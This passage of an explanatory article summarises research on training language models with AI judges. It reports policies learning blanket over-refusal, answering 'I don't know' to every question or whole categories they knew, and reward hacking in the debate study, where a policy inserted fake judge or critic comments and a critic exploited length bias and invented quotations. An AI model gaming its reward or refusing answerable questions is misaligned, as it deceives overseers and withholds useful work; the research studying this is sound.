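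References can also fail when the comparison is too literal. On another dataset, NQ-open, matching answers against the text of the answer key rejected 37% to 39% of right answers. In four of six runs that used this matching, Qwen ended up answering "I don't know" to every question.

Other ways to make policies more cautious had mixed results. Telling the Qwen judge to accept only answers it was certain about hardly changed its verdicts. A reward of 0.85 for "I don't know" avoided the lost category, but Qwen still gave about twice as many wrong answers with the Qwen judge as with the answer key.

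A more promising method relies on agreement among the policy's own answers. Before training, Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each question. If at least 20 matched, they treated that answer as correct, and otherwise they rewarded only "I don't know". Across six combinations of policy and dataset, the average true reward was 0.2 points lower than with the answer key, and policies refused to answer about 10% of the questions on known former-state capitals. The method did 3.4 points worse where Qwen was overconfident, so a developer still needs some labels to choose the cutoff.

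#### Why overall figures hid the loss

Accuracy and abstention rates don't show which questions a policy has stopped answering. Strict judges mainly moved refusals from one kind of question to another. Per 100 new questions, policies trained with strict judges refused 25.5 whose answers they knew, compared with 26.6 for policies that abstained equally often after training with random rejections.

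A lost category can also be too small to noticeably change the overall abstention rate. Llama could correctly name only 11 former-state capitals among its 750 test questions, so refusing all of them would raise the rate by 1.5 points. In the experiment that changed only the 12 verdicts, the policies that lost the category abstained on 6% of questions, compared with 8% for those that kept it.

A developer can look for this problem before training by taking answers that the untrained policy gives consistently and counting how many the judge rejects for each type of question. After training, the developer can count refusals by question type. The first check is not very reliable. For Llama, its ranking of question types correlated with later refusals at 0.65 under the strictest threshold but only 0.14 under the milder one. Broad groups can also hide a problem, as when rejections of former states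 are grouped with questions about familiar countries.

The experiment covers short factual questions and fairly small models. Yue and Vance found a second lost category, questions asking which country something is in, but both categories came from PopQA. They also tried an open-ended task. The judges' mistaken rejections did not cluster by category in that task, so they could not test whether the same loss occurs there.

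The finding that single errors stay on their own questions also depends on a penalty that kept the policy close to its starting point. Without that penalty, two Llama runs with a lenient judge ended with 38.6% accuracy on new questions, down from 74.9%.

### Debate as an alternative

Debate gives the judge an argument against the answer instead of adding votes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The trained model learned both to write a solution, as the solver, and to argue that the solution was wrong, as the critic. The judge then read both and voted eight times. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25.

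Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% with the judge alone. Training with an exact answer check reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the exact check.

Debate helped more later in training. Without a critic, the judge's verdicts became less accurate, and the policy's accuracy fell while its reward rose. The policy learned to insert comments that appeared to come from the judge or a critic, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. With debate, both the judge's performance and the policy's accuracy held up much longer, which is useful when a developer has no answer key to show when to stop training.

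The critic can exploit the judge too. In early trials, it wrote increasingly long critiques and won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but may also have stopped the critic from explaining subtle errors. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions didn't help in the long run, because the reward for winning outweighed the instruction.

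When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable and brought accuracy close to that of debate with the normal judge. The team also had the judge compare two solutions without a critic, but the policy exploited this reward faster than a reward based on single solutions.

Debate takes longer to reach its peak, partly because only half of each training batch improves the solver. The critic also has to learn alongside the solver, since fixed critics did no better than the judge alone. Kenton and colleagues tested only mathematics. A concurrent study by Wells and colleagues, with a similar design, found that the critic increasingly exploited the judge. The setups differed, however, because the policy in Wells's study had almost mastered the easier problems before training. Kenton's team thinks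 this led Wells's team to limit the policy's reasoning artificially.
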